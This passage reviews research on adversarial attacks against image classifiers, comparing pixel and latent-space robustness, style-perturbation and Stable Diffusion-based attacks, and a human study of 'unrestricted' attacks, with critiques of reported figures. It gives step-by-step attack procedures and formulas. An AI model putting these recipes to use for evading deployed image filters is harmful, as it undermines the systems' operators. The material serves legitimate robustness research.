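### Networks trained against each attack

Training with noise is a mild form of robust training. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on PGD attacks instead of noise, using pixel attacks for some, latent attacks for others and both for the rest. Their largest network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under PGD in each space.

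| Dataset | Training | Clean | PGD on pixels | PGD on codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| | pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| | latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| | both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| | pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| | latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
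| | both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| ImageNet | standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| | pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| | latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| | both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

The network trained on pixel attacks and the one trained on latent attacks swap ranks between pixel space and latent space on all three datasets, by wide margins. Each withstands the attack it was trained on but has little resistance to the other. Training on both attacks keeps most of each benefit, so the two kinds of robustness are compatible.

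The comparison with the standard network fits the CelebA result less well. Training on pixel attacks raised latent accuracy a little on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, latent accuracy rose from 3.41 to 8.51 per cent while clean accuracy fell by 11 points. Predicting latent accuracy from clean accuracy alone would have put the two networks in the opposite order. However, Xiao and colleagues report only one latent budget per dataset, and at that budget both networks misclassify nearly all the attacked images. The two networks might compare differently at a smaller budget.

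Xiao and colleagues say in their abstract that on-manifold examples have greater attack rates than off-manifold ones. In the table, however, the pixel attack did more damage to the standard MNIST and ImageNet networks. The comparison means little in any case, because they set the latent budgets by the quality of the generated images and the pixel budgets by convention.

A second experiment avoids this problem by setting the perturbation budget in pixel space. Xiao and colleagues computed the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most and least, and confined an L2 attack to one group or the other. The attack reduced a standard network's accuracy to 12 per cent when limited to the 500 directions of greatest variation, and to 22 per cent when limited to the 500 of least variation. Perturbations of equal size therefore did more damage along the directions in which real images vary most. For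 an adversarially trained network and 1,000 directions, they report accuracies of 58.74 and 66.43 per cent, but in the text they attribute the lower one to the directions of least variation. This contradicts their conclusion, so one of the two is presumably a mistake.

### Why pixel training neglects the manifold

Xiao and colleagues derive this neglect from a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian and training fits its mean and variances. The loss for a displaced point grows with the squared displacement divided by the variance in that direction. A pixel attacker with a fixed budget therefore raises the loss most by moving the point in the directions where real images vary least. If the variance in a direction is zero, the loss becomes infinite.

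Adversarial training responds by acting as if the cloud were wider. For a direction with true variance $\lambda$, the solution multiplies the variance by

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{L\lambda}+\frac14}$$

where $L$ is now a penalty on the attacker, lower for larger budgets. Take $L=1$. A direction with variance 4 widens by a factor of about 1.5, and one with variance 0.04 by a factor of about 30. Almost all the protection goes to the thin directions. If the attack works in latent space, and the data lie exactly on the manifold, $\lambda$ drops out of the formula and every on-manifold direction widens by the same factor, about 2.6 at $L=1$. A latent step already counts distance in standard deviations, so the attacker has no reason to prefer thin directions.

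The derivation slightly alters the min-max problem to make it solvable, and it concerns a fitted Gaussian rather than a neural network. But Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in attacked images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training in pixel space enlarged the smallest variances, and training in latent space enlarged the largest.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by following the decision boundary, the surface in input space where a classifier's answer changes. They picture the image manifold as a flat sheet with cats and other objects scattered across it. In their account, training first pulls the boundary close to the whole sheet, then presses shallow dimples into it so that it passes just below the cats and just above everything else. A tiny step straight up or down then crosses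 the boundary, while a step along the sheet has to go much further.

Adversarial training makes the dimples in the decision boundary deeper. Shamir and colleagues expect training on random noise to have the same effect, because most directions in pixel space lead off the manifold and random noise is therefore mostly perpendicular to it. The distance to the boundary grows off the manifold but changes little along the manifold. Buzhinsky and colleagues measured this pattern on CelebA, where noise training quadrupled the pixel distance and barely changed the latent distance.

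Shamir and colleagues could directly observe the decision boundary clinging to the manifold and forming dimples only in two and three dimensions. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder and split PGD perturbations into parts along and perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone was nearly enough to change the classifier's answer. The part along the manifold barely affected the output, although it resembled a meaningful edit, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2. These results are good evidence about the direction of pixel attacks on ordinary networks. Shamir and colleagues inferred from their model that adversarial training does not change the on-manifold distance, but the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that it increases the distance somewhat.

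### Larger networks

Buzhinsky and colleagues added a small trial on ImageNet with four standard pretrained classifiers and one robust one, using BigGAN, a large image generator, as the decoder. The robust classifier's pixel severity was 0.0110, about 14 times that of the best standard network. It also had the highest latent severity on generated images, but its lead was only 5 per cent, with 0.077 against 0.074 for the best standard network. A standard ResNet-18 had the highest latent accuracy, at 33.2 per cent against 29.7 per cent for the robust classifier. Clean accuracy was again an imperfect guide, since the robust classifier led in latent severity with a clean accuracy of only 52.2 per cent.

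If latent robustness does follow clean accuracy, the loss of clean accuracy from robust training matters for any latent ranking. More recent work on larger models does not repeat the comparison, but it shows that this loss remains large. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports clean accuracies between 50 and 84 per cent for robust ImageNet models at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, against 93.58 per cent for a reference model without robust training. The loss is still substantial when the two models share an architecture.

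*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of a class's "perceptual manifold", the set of images that a network assigns to that class. Among CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, and ImageNet models showed the same trend. This seems hard to reconcile with the view of Shamir and colleagues that adversarial training deepens the dimples and otherwise has little effect on the boundary, though it does fit their picture of how much room lies off the natural-image manifold. Even for the most robust models, two estimation methods gave about 250 and 150 dimensions, compared with about 10 and 24 for natural images.

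## Image attacks that edit style features or Stable Diffusion codes

Buzhinsky and colleagues needed a separate generative model for every class. Other latent attacks use general-purpose networks, such as the early layers of an image classifier or Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and can start from almost any photograph. Papers on these attacks mostly compare attacks rather than models. An attack with a looser limit on its changes will usually look stronger, so these comparisons depend on how far each attack moved the image.

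### Changing an image's style statistics

In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) adapted style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. They took the activations of an inner layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. These activations are divided into channels, each a grid of numbers showing where some visual pattern occurs. They treated the mean and standard deviation of each channel as the image's style, and the pattern of highs and lows that remains after removing them as its content.

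The encoder is the first part of VGG-19 and stays fixed. To train the decoder, Xu and colleagues take two training images of the same class and adjust the first image's activations so that each channel has the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in the second. The decoder learns to produce an image with the content of the first and the style of the second. Xu and colleagues assume that two images of the same class differ mainly in style.

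The attack then works on a single image:

1. Encode the image to get activations $B$, and compute the mean $\mu_c$ of each channel $c$.
2. Rescale each channel's mean and its variation around the mean by separate factors:

$$B'_{hwc}=e^{\tau^\sigma_c}\,(B_{hwc}-\mu_c)+e^{\tau^\mu_c}\,\mu_c,\qquad |\tau^\sigma_c|,\,|\tau^\mu_c|\le\epsilon$$

3. Decode $B'$ and pass the resulting image to the target classifier.
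4. Adjust the factors by gradient descent to make the classifier fail, while keeping the decoded image's activations close to $B'$. Repeat from step 2.

Untargeted attacks use $\epsilon=\ln 1.5$, so each mean and standard deviation can shrink by up to a third or grow by up to half. This budget limits the style statistics but not the pixel changes. The layer used for ImageNet has 512 channels, so the attacker controls 1,024 numbers instead of 150,528 colour values. The attacker knows the target classifier's parameters, and the attack produces an ordinary image file that anyone could submit.

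### Results on networks defended in pixel space

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) report the accuracy of several defended networks in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, the published version of the paper. The "decoded only" column is a control in which the image passes through the encoder and decoder without any change in style.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | PGD | Decoded only | Style attack |
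|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | adversarial training with domain adaptation | 84.84% | 52.84% | 84.81% | 2.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training | 77.84% | 41.43% | 77.35% | 7.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.97% | 54.02% | 84.01% | 8.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | PixelDP, a certified defence | 44.3% | 30.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | feature denoising, untargeted attack | 61.25% | 12.50% | 64.00% | 1.25% |
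| ImageNet | feature denoising, targeted attack | 61.25% | 42.60% | 64.68% | 11.41% |

The control shows that the decoder's errors do not cause the failures. Every defence loses most of its accuracy under the style attack, so pixel defences give little protection against changes of style. However, the three CIFAR-10 defences rank in the same order under both attacks, so the results do not show that the choice of space changes which defence is best.

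A smaller experiment does show a reversal. Xu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on PGD attacks and another on style attacks, both on CIFAR-10. Against the PGD-trained network, PGD succeeded on 44.2 per cent of images and the style attack on 94.0 per cent. Against the style-trained network, PGD succeeded on 92.7 per cent and the style attack on 73.3 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with pixel and latent training, though style training gave much weaker protection in its own space. Style training also ran for only 25 epochs, compared with 100 for PGD training, because each style attack used in training took 400 steps.

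The style attack also evaded a detector that looks for unusual reactions to added noise. On CIFAR-10, this detector flagged 99.61 per cent of PGD images and 0.04 per cent of style-attacked ones.

### Large changes in pixels, similar changes in features

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD changed the pixels by an L2 distance of 1.51 and the style attack by 4.08. In the encoder's features, the distances were almost equal, at 41.71 for PGD and 43.38 for the style attack. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the pixel distances were 9.24 for PGD and 54.89 for the style attack, and the feature distances were 227 and 236. Xu and colleagues take the similar feature distances as a sign that their attack makes only modest changes in feature space.

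However, before measuring the feature distance, they subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which removes the statistics that the attack changes. With a perfect decoder, the measured distance would be zero no matter how much the style changed. The figures therefore show that the style attack disturbs an image's content features about as much as PGD does, but they don't measure the size of the style change.

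The pixel distances also need correcting for decoder error. On ImageNet, decoding an image without changing its style moved it by 44.67, so the decoder caused most of the 54.89 distance.

### The study of 110 users

Xu and colleagues showed 110 people an original photograph and its attacked version side by side for three seconds and asked which was more realistic. If people couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the attacked image half the time. They chose it 41.9 per cent of the time, which Xu and colleagues describe as "largely imperceptible".

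That figure is an average over eleven attack strengths, including one with no change of style. The data behind their chart show how much the strength matters:

| Largest factor on the style statistics | Attacked image chosen | Accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (decoded only) | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| 1.15 | 49.0% | 42.2% |
| 1.25 | 46.0% | 14.1% |
| 1.5 (default for untargeted attacks) | 35.8% | 4.7% |

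People made 500 judgements at each strength, so the standard error is about 2 percentage points. At the default strength, they could clearly tell that something was wrong more often than not. At a factor of 1.25, they did little better than chance, and the attack still defeated ResNet-50 on most images. The attack may need the stronger setting to defeat the defended networks, but Xu and colleagues didn't run the full range of strengths on them.

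In separate comparisons, people preferred the style attack's images to those from a version of Stutz and colleagues' latent attack 73 per cent of the time, which supports the decision to leave content features unchanged. On the defended ImageNet network, people preferred PGD images to style-attacked ones in 60 per cent of choices, though PGD succeeded only 58 per cent of the time, against 88 per cent for the style attack.

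### Latent Transfer Attack step by step

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reconstructs general photographs much better than a decoder trained for one small dataset. The Latent Transfer Attack of Shaar and colleagues searches this autoencoder's codes for adversarial images. The attacker knows everything about the surrogate model but cannot query the victim model.

1. Encode the photograph at 256 by 256 pixels as a code $z_0$, which holds 4,096 numbers in place of 196,608 colour values, and set $z=z_0$.
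2. Decode $z$ and make four random variants of the image. Each variant has a side of between 224 and 288 pixels, a random interpolation method and a crop shifted by up to 8 pixels from the centre.
3. Run the surrogate on the four variants and average its loss. The decoder's output is larger than most classifiers' input, and an attack tuned to a single way of resizing might fail under another.
4. Add the soft penalty for colour values outside the 16/255 limit.
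5. Update $z$ with Adam, a standard gradient optimiser.
6. At every tenth step, blur the change $z-z_0$ with a small Gaussian filter to suppress local artefacts.
7. Stop after 150 steps and decode the final code.

With $t_k$ for the random transformations, $f$ for the surrogate and $n$ for the number of colour values, the quantity to minimise is

$$-\frac14\sum_{k=1}^{4}L\big(f(t_k(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),y\big)+\frac{10}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\Big(0,\;|\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i-x_i|-\frac{16}{255}\Big)$$

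The penalty is easy to offset. If a tenth of the colour values overshoot the limit by 32 levels, the penalty is $10\times0.1\times32/255\approx0.13$. The attack offsets this if the overshoot lowers the surrogate's probability for the correct label from 10 per cent to 8.8 per cent.

### Where the transfer gains come from

P2FA, which changes pixels to disrupt the surrogate's inner features, scored the 83.4 per cent average that Latent Transfer Attack beat with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The nine individual scores for BFA, a similar attack, average 83.9 per cent, slightly above P2FA, although the paper reports BFA's average as 82.7. All these averages include ResNet-50 itself. On the eight other classifiers, Latent Transfer Attack averages 88.7 per cent and BFA 82.2.

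The latent attack's whole advantage comes from vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, unlike convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. On the four transformer targets, the latent attack succeeds 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent for the best competitor. On the four convolutional targets other than the surrogate, it averages 90.9 per cent, below both P2FA (94.5) and BFA (91.6).

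The lead also varies with the surrogate. It is 1.8 points with ResNet-152 and 19.1 points with VGG-16, where the latent attack reaches 98.4 per cent. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the latent attack averages 70.8 per cent against five defences, compared with 47.9 per cent for the best competitor. One of these defences is DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to clean it.

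### Image quality and the soft pixel limit

Shaar and colleagues report four measures of image quality: PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID. Higher is better for the first two and lower for the last two. PSNR, in decibels, is a logarithmic measure of the mean squared pixel change. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. The table gives the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. DiffAttack is a diffusion-based attack with no pixel budget, and the other competitors work in pixel space.

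| Attack | Average success | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 83.4% | 26.92 | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 |
| BFA | 83.9% | 26.88 | 0.759 | 0.271 | 111.2 |
| MFAA | 67.0% | 27.00 | 0.761 | 0.270 | 106.0 |
| ANDA | 74.1% | 27.02 | 0.759 | 0.285 | 100.0 |
| GI-FGSM | 52.2% | 25.86 | 0.718 | 0.323 | 95.8 |
| ILPD | 74.4% | 25.01 | 0.695 | 0.302 | 114.7 |
| DiffAttack | 51.1% | 23.31 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 |
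| Latent Transfer Attack | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 |

Latent Transfer Attack ranks last on PSNR, sixth of eight on SSIM, and third on both LPIPS and FID. Its ranks are similar with ResNet-152, where it has a PSNR of 21.99, an SSIM of 0.735, an LPIPS of 0.238 and an FID of 100.3. Its images are clearly worse with VGG-16, where it ranks last on PSNR (18.75) and SSIM (0.618) and second to last on LPIPS (0.320), although it is still third on FID (99.0).

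The PSNR figures also show that the attack exceeds its nominal budget. If no colour value changes by more than 16/255, the mean squared change is at most $(16/255)^2$, and PSNR cannot fall below

$$-10\log_{10}\big((16/255)^2\big)\approx 24.05\text{ dB}$$

An average of 22.26 is therefore impossible under a hard limit of 16/255. It corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels per colour value, compared with 11.5 for P2FA. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the latent attack's changes grow to about 29 levels, and its lead is also largest. When Shaar and colleagues varied the nominal limit from 4/255 to 32/255, the success rate stayed between about 89.5 and 89.9 per cent, so the limit does little to constrain the attack.

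The comparison is therefore unfair as a test under a pixel budget. Shaar and colleagues avoid a hard limit because clipping the pixels and re-encoding the result would disturb the latent code. But they could have clipped the finished image once, without re-encoding it, and measured how many attacks still worked.

The comparison looks better if the attacker's real constraint is visibility. Latent Transfer Attack and P2FA have nearly the same LPIPS with ResNet-50. In a small study, eight people judged single images as original or modified. They labelled as original 19.0 per cent of the latent attack's images, 11.5 per cent of P2FA's, 19.2 per cent of GI-FGSM's, 57.0 per cent of DiffAttack's and 91.5 per cent of clean photographs. So the latent attack is easy to spot, about as easy as the pixel attacks.

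### The latent space or the random transformations?

Shaar and colleagues removed parts of their attack to see what each contributes. All the results below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Version | Average success | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| encode and decode, no attack | 10.2% | 25.98 | 0.118 |
| code search only | 96.8% | 19.87 | 0.369 |
| with pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 | 0.363 |
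| with random transformations | 98.1% | 19.31 | 0.387 |
| with smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 | 0.204 |
| with transformations and penalty | 98.2% | 19.76 | 0.381 |
| with transformations and smoothing | 90.3% | 22.06 | 0.237 |
| with penalty and smoothing | 81.9% | 23.09 | 0.203 |
| all three | 89.9% | 22.26 | 0.235 |

The paper's claim that the random transformations are the main driver of transfer holds only with smoothing, when they add about 8 points. Without smoothing they add 1.3, because searching the codes alone already succeeds on 96.8 per cent of images. But the images from that unsmoothed search are far more distorted than those of any competing attack, with an LPIPS of 0.369.

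A fairer comparison uses versions with similar distortion. Without the random transformations, the smoothed and penalised attack succeeds 81.9 per cent of the time at an LPIPS of 0.203, close to P2FA's 83.4 per cent at 0.232. The latent space alone therefore seems to give roughly P2FA's strength with slightly less visible changes, and the transformations seem to account for most of the attack's lead. No experiment tests a pixel attack with the same transformations and loose penalty, so the advantage of the codes themselves remains uncertain.

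*Latent Magic* (Zheng, 2023) helps to fill this gap with a simpler attack that takes 30 gradient steps on Stable Diffusion codes, with no random transformations, smoothing or pixel penalty. Zheng compared it with PGD at an L-infinity limit of 10/255 and with FGSM, a single-step gradient attack. The table gives the average accuracy of the three classifiers other than the surrogate, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

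| Surrogate | PGD | FGSM | Latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 53.3% | 57.8% | 39.9% |
| FocalNet | 56.8% | 60.8% | 41.0% |
| ViT-B | 75.1% | 62.7% | 67.0% |

The latent search transfers better than PGD from all three surrogates, so random transformations aren't necessary for an advantage over it. But plain PGD is a weak transfer attack, and FGSM beats the latent search when the surrogate is the transformer ViT-B. The latent search also has no pixel limit, and in one of Zheng's examples a colour value changed by 82 per cent of its full range.

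On Zheng's own quality score, which weighs lost accuracy against lost SSIM, the latent search scores about seven to ten times as high as PGD. But for the latent search, the score counts only the SSIM lost after the autoencoder has reconstructed the image, while for PGD it counts all the SSIM lost relative to the original. Zheng concedes that this comparison is not fair. The paper's more useful point is that an attack that fools the Inception network used to compute FID may change the FID score without changing how the image looks.

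### Do smooth changes transfer better?

Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer results to the frequency of the changes. Low-frequency changes vary slowly across the picture, while high-frequency changes vary from one pixel to the next. For 100 photographs, they subtracted the original from the attacked image, applied a Fourier transform to the difference and averaged the power at each frequency. The latent attack concentrated more of its power at low frequencies than any competing attack. They argue that these low-frequency changes affect broad features that different architectures share, and that smooth changes are harder for cleaning methods to remove.

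This is plausible, especially for defences that remove noise, but the analysis only shows that smooth changes and high transfer occur together. The ablations even seem to be evidence against the idea. Smoothing the code removes high-frequency content but lowers success from 96.8 to 82.0 per cent. However, smoothing also makes the whole change smaller, which could explain the drop. A better test would hold the size of the change fixed and vary only its frequency.

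### Attacks that run the diffusion process

Latent Transfer Attack uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. DiffAttack and ACA also use its denoising network, which turns noise into an image code in many small steps. Both work backwards from a photograph to a partly noisy code, change that code to fool a surrogate model, and then denoise and decode it. This denoising can blend the adversarial change into natural-looking detail, but it can also alter parts of the scene.

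DiffAttack goes back only five steps, which keeps the result close to the original. While searching, it disrupts the attention that links parts of the picture to words in the prompt, and uses the network's attention between image regions to preserve the layout. Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) searches for a code on the diffusion model's approximation of the natural-image manifold and allows much larger changes of content. In one example, it added a second aircraft. Zheng shows a case in which even DiffAttack replaced a vegetable and erased a watermark. The next section reports human ratings of both attacks.

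*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) updates the weights of the denoising network 100 times for each photograph, using a loss that rewards misclassification by the surrogate and penalises pixel distance from the original. It then adds noise to the photograph's code and uses the adapted network to remove it, with further guidance from the surrogate's gradients. The attack therefore searches over network weights, although the victim still receives an ordinary image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TRAIL averages 75.1 per cent success on seven other classifiers, compared with 67.3 for DiffAttack and 63.3 for ACA.

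DiffAttack's results differ a lot between papers. For transfer from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, Xue and colleagues report 80.7 per cent success and Shaar and colleagues report 51.0. For transfer from ResNet-50 to MobileNet-V2, the figures are 77.0 and 51.5. In most comparisons, these gaps are larger than the lead either group reports for its own attack, so a ranking of attacks means little unless the same group ran all of them.

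### Searching with queries instead of a surrogate

All the transfer attacks above depend on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the surrogate and lets the attacker query the victim, which returns its probability for every class but no gradients.

The attack follows DiffAttack in going back five denoising steps. It then searches at six points, once on the noisy code and once after each denoising step. At each point it tries random directions $u_k$, records how each one changes a score $S$, and combines them into an estimate of the gradient:

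$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\big(S(z+\eta u_k)-S(z)\big)\,u_k$$

Here $S$ is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class, $\eta=0.05$ is the length of a trial step and $q=30$ is the number of directions. The attack moves every entry of the code by a fixed amount in the direction of the estimate's sign. Each entry can move by at most 0.1 at each of the six points, but the total latent change and the pixel change have no separate limits.

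Chen and colleagues tested four adversarially trained classifiers, three based on Inception-v3 and one on Inception-ResNet-v2. They allowed 60 or 120 queries per search point, which gives up to 360 or 720 per image.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Average accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 83.2% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | surrogate's gradients, no queries | 43.9% | 65.4 |
| ACA | surrogate's gradients, no queries | 35.4% | 64.8 |
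| APA-GC | surrogate's gradients, no queries | 16.5% | 72.0 |
| query attack, 60 per point | victim's probabilities, up to 360 queries | 15.5% | 59.2 |
| query attack, 120 per point | victim's probabilities, up to 720 queries | 9.6% | 59.2 |

Chen and colleagues compute FID against a separate reference set, so even unaltered photographs score 57.8, and 59.2 is close to the best possible score. On eleven undefended classifiers, the query attack with 60 queries per point had an LPIPS of 0.108, compared with 0.143 for DiffAttack and 0.386 for ACA.

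The large gap between the query attack and DiffAttack combines the effects of two advantages of the query attack, a different search and direct information about the victim. APA-GC, another diffusion-based transfer attack, comes within one percentage point of the 60-query result without querying the victim, though it has the worst FID. Chen and colleagues show that a few hundred queries are enough to break these classifiers through a diffusion model. They adapted their search from existing pixel attacks but did not run the pixel versions with the same number of queries, so it is unclear whether the same number would achieve less in pixel space.

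Adversarial training helped very little against this attack. With 60 queries per point, an ordinary Inception-v3 kept 10.8 per cent accuracy and its three adversarially trained versions kept between 12.1 and 15.9 per cent. The four defended classifiers ranked in the same order under the query attack as they did on clean accuracy, with Inception-ResNet-v2 first. DiffAttack gave the same order, apart from a tie for last place.

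Chen and colleagues lowered the average accuracy further, to 5.5 per cent, by steering the denoising network towards the class that the victim model ranked second. This raised the FID to 67.8. It also increases the risk that the image starts to show that second class, in which case the victim model's new prediction may be partly right. The researchers checked the images with automatic measures and visual examples, but these do not establish that most people would still give the images their original labels.

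## A human test of six attacks meant to look natural

A pixel budget limits the attacker and gives some assurance that people won't notice the change. Attacks such as DiffAttack and ACA have no such budget, so researchers call them *unrestricted*, and the claim that their images look natural needs separate evidence. Many papers on these attacks offer only automatic image scores or ratings from a small group of people. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 people to rate images from six unrestricted attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. On average, people rated the altered images from each attack as clearly less real than genuine photographs.

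### A definition with a human tolerance

Researchers had earlier used looser definitions. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which the attacker had to submit an unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle that a model confidently mislabelled. The picture could look edited.

Fazlija and colleagues require more. They start from an image $x$ that has exactly one correct label and that the model classifies correctly. The attacker turns it into $x'$ by a transformation that no Lp limit on the pixels defines. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

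1. **Label preservation:** people would most often give $x'$ the same label as $x$.
2. **Attack success:** the model gives $x'$ a different label.
3. **Imperceptibility:** the mean human rating of how modified the images look differs from that of real images by at most a tolerance $\Delta$.

With $R_H$ for the human rating and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average, the third condition is

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big|\le\Delta$$

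An altered image must look as if it came from the same source as the original images, not meet an ideal of photographic quality. ImageNet contains many old and badly lit photographs, so an altered image with the same flaws can pass. The definition also allows a limit on changes in latent space. ACA has such a limit but still counts as unrestricted because it doesn't limit changes to pixels.

The third condition applies to a set of images as a whole, so an attack could pass with some obvious edits if other images raised the average. The study also did not test the first condition, because participants rated how modified an image looked but did not say what it showed. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Four ordinary classifiers were about 99 per cent accurate on the original photographs and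 between 27 and 36 per cent accurate on ACA's versions. Accuracy may have dropped because the attack transfers well, but also because some of its images may no longer show the original object clearly.

### How people rated the images

Fazlija and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They chose it so that attackers would have to go beyond the usual small pixel changes. They collected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that this model classified correctly with high confidence, each with one recognisable object and no watermark, filter or other visible edit. They ran every attack on every photograph and showed people only the images that fooled the model.

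Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and earned about £9 an hour. They had to use a desktop or laptop computer, speak fluent English and report normal colour vision. The study then had three stages:

1. Participants identified digits in five colour-vision plates. A single mistake disqualified them.
2. They read instructions with examples of edited photographs, then picked the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues had made these edits by hand in a photo editor, to avoid favouring any attack.
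3. They rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, one at a time and in random order, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

The third stage also included six attention checks, such as a picture with a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Anyone who failed two was excluded. Of the 128 people invited for the first attack, 74 remained at the end. Two groups of 61 rated the other colour attacks, and a group of 50 rated each diffusion attack. Participants gave 34,600 ratings in total across the six attacks.

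Participants judged whether a picture looked edited, without ever seeing an altered image beside its original. This is harder than spotting the difference between two versions.

### Testing whether two averages are close

An ordinary significance test is used to detect a difference between two averages. If the result is not significant, the averages may be close, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the averages are too far apart to count as equivalent, and that assumption is rejected only if the data give strong enough evidence against it.

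Let $d$ be the mean rating of real photographs minus that of altered images. Fazlija and colleagues ran two one-sided tests, one to rule out a $d$ below −0.2 and one to rule out a $d$ above 0.2. An attack passes only if both results are significant at the 5 per cent level. They estimated $d$ with a statistical model that allows for different participants having rated different images.

They derived the tolerance of 0.2 from the ratings of real photographs. For each colour attack, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and recorded how much the group averages varied. In the most variable experiment, the averages ranged from 0.748 to 1.114 around a mean of 0.921, so none was more than 0.193 from the mean. The tolerance therefore reflects normal variation between groups of raters and doesn't measure how suspicious an image must look before someone acts on it. It probably understates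 even that variation, because groups of 50 drawn from only 74 people overlap heavily.

### All six attacks failed

The exact tolerance makes no difference to the result. The table orders the attacks from the smallest gap to the largest.

| Attack | Type | Photographs on which it fooled the model | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
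| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance of 0.2. The p-value for the upper limit was about 1.000 for every attack, so the gap was clearly larger than the tolerance. This is stronger evidence than a failed equivalence test normally gives, which is only that a study has not established closeness. The gap averaged 2.14 points across all six experiments, or about 1.7 standard deviations of the ratings.

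Fazlija and colleagues expected more sophisticated attacks to be more convincing, and the results only partly supported this. The diffusion attacks had a smaller average gap than the colour attacks, 1.79 points compared with 2.43. But SemanticAdv, the simplest of the six, did better than DiffAttack and both other colour attacks. It shifts an image's hue and saturation but not its brightness, which tends to make the picture slightly greyish. The other two colour attacks recolour separate regions. cAdv uses a colourisation network and often leaves distinct patches, while NCF takes its colours from a library of realistic ones but still produces garish pictures.

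DiffAttack often made textures unnaturally smooth or damaged lettering. AdvPP, which draws its images from a fine-tuned diffusion model, sharpened edges and bent parts of the background. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, people took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. They also trusted the real photographs less, so the gap between the ratings of real and altered images is a better measure than the rating of the altered images alone, which would rank SemanticAdv above ACA.

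### Success and visibility

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with its imperceptibility, but their figures suggest that more successful attacks are generally easier to see. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.71. Six attacks are too few to be sure of this, but a seventh study fits the pattern. It tested GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack related to the winner of a 2021 competition, with 50 more raters. The gap was 1.01, the smallest of all, and the attack fooled the model on only 3.6 per cent of photographs.

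Selection may explain part of the pattern. People rated AdvPP on the 241 photographs where it worked, which may have been the easiest to attack and needed the smallest changes. NCF worked on about 2,700 photographs, including many that the other attacks could not turn into adversarial examples.

Among images from the same attack, visibility was only weakly correlated with transfer. Fazlija and colleagues compared each image's human rating with how many of four other classifiers it fooled, and found rank correlations ranging from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv.

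### Language models as judges

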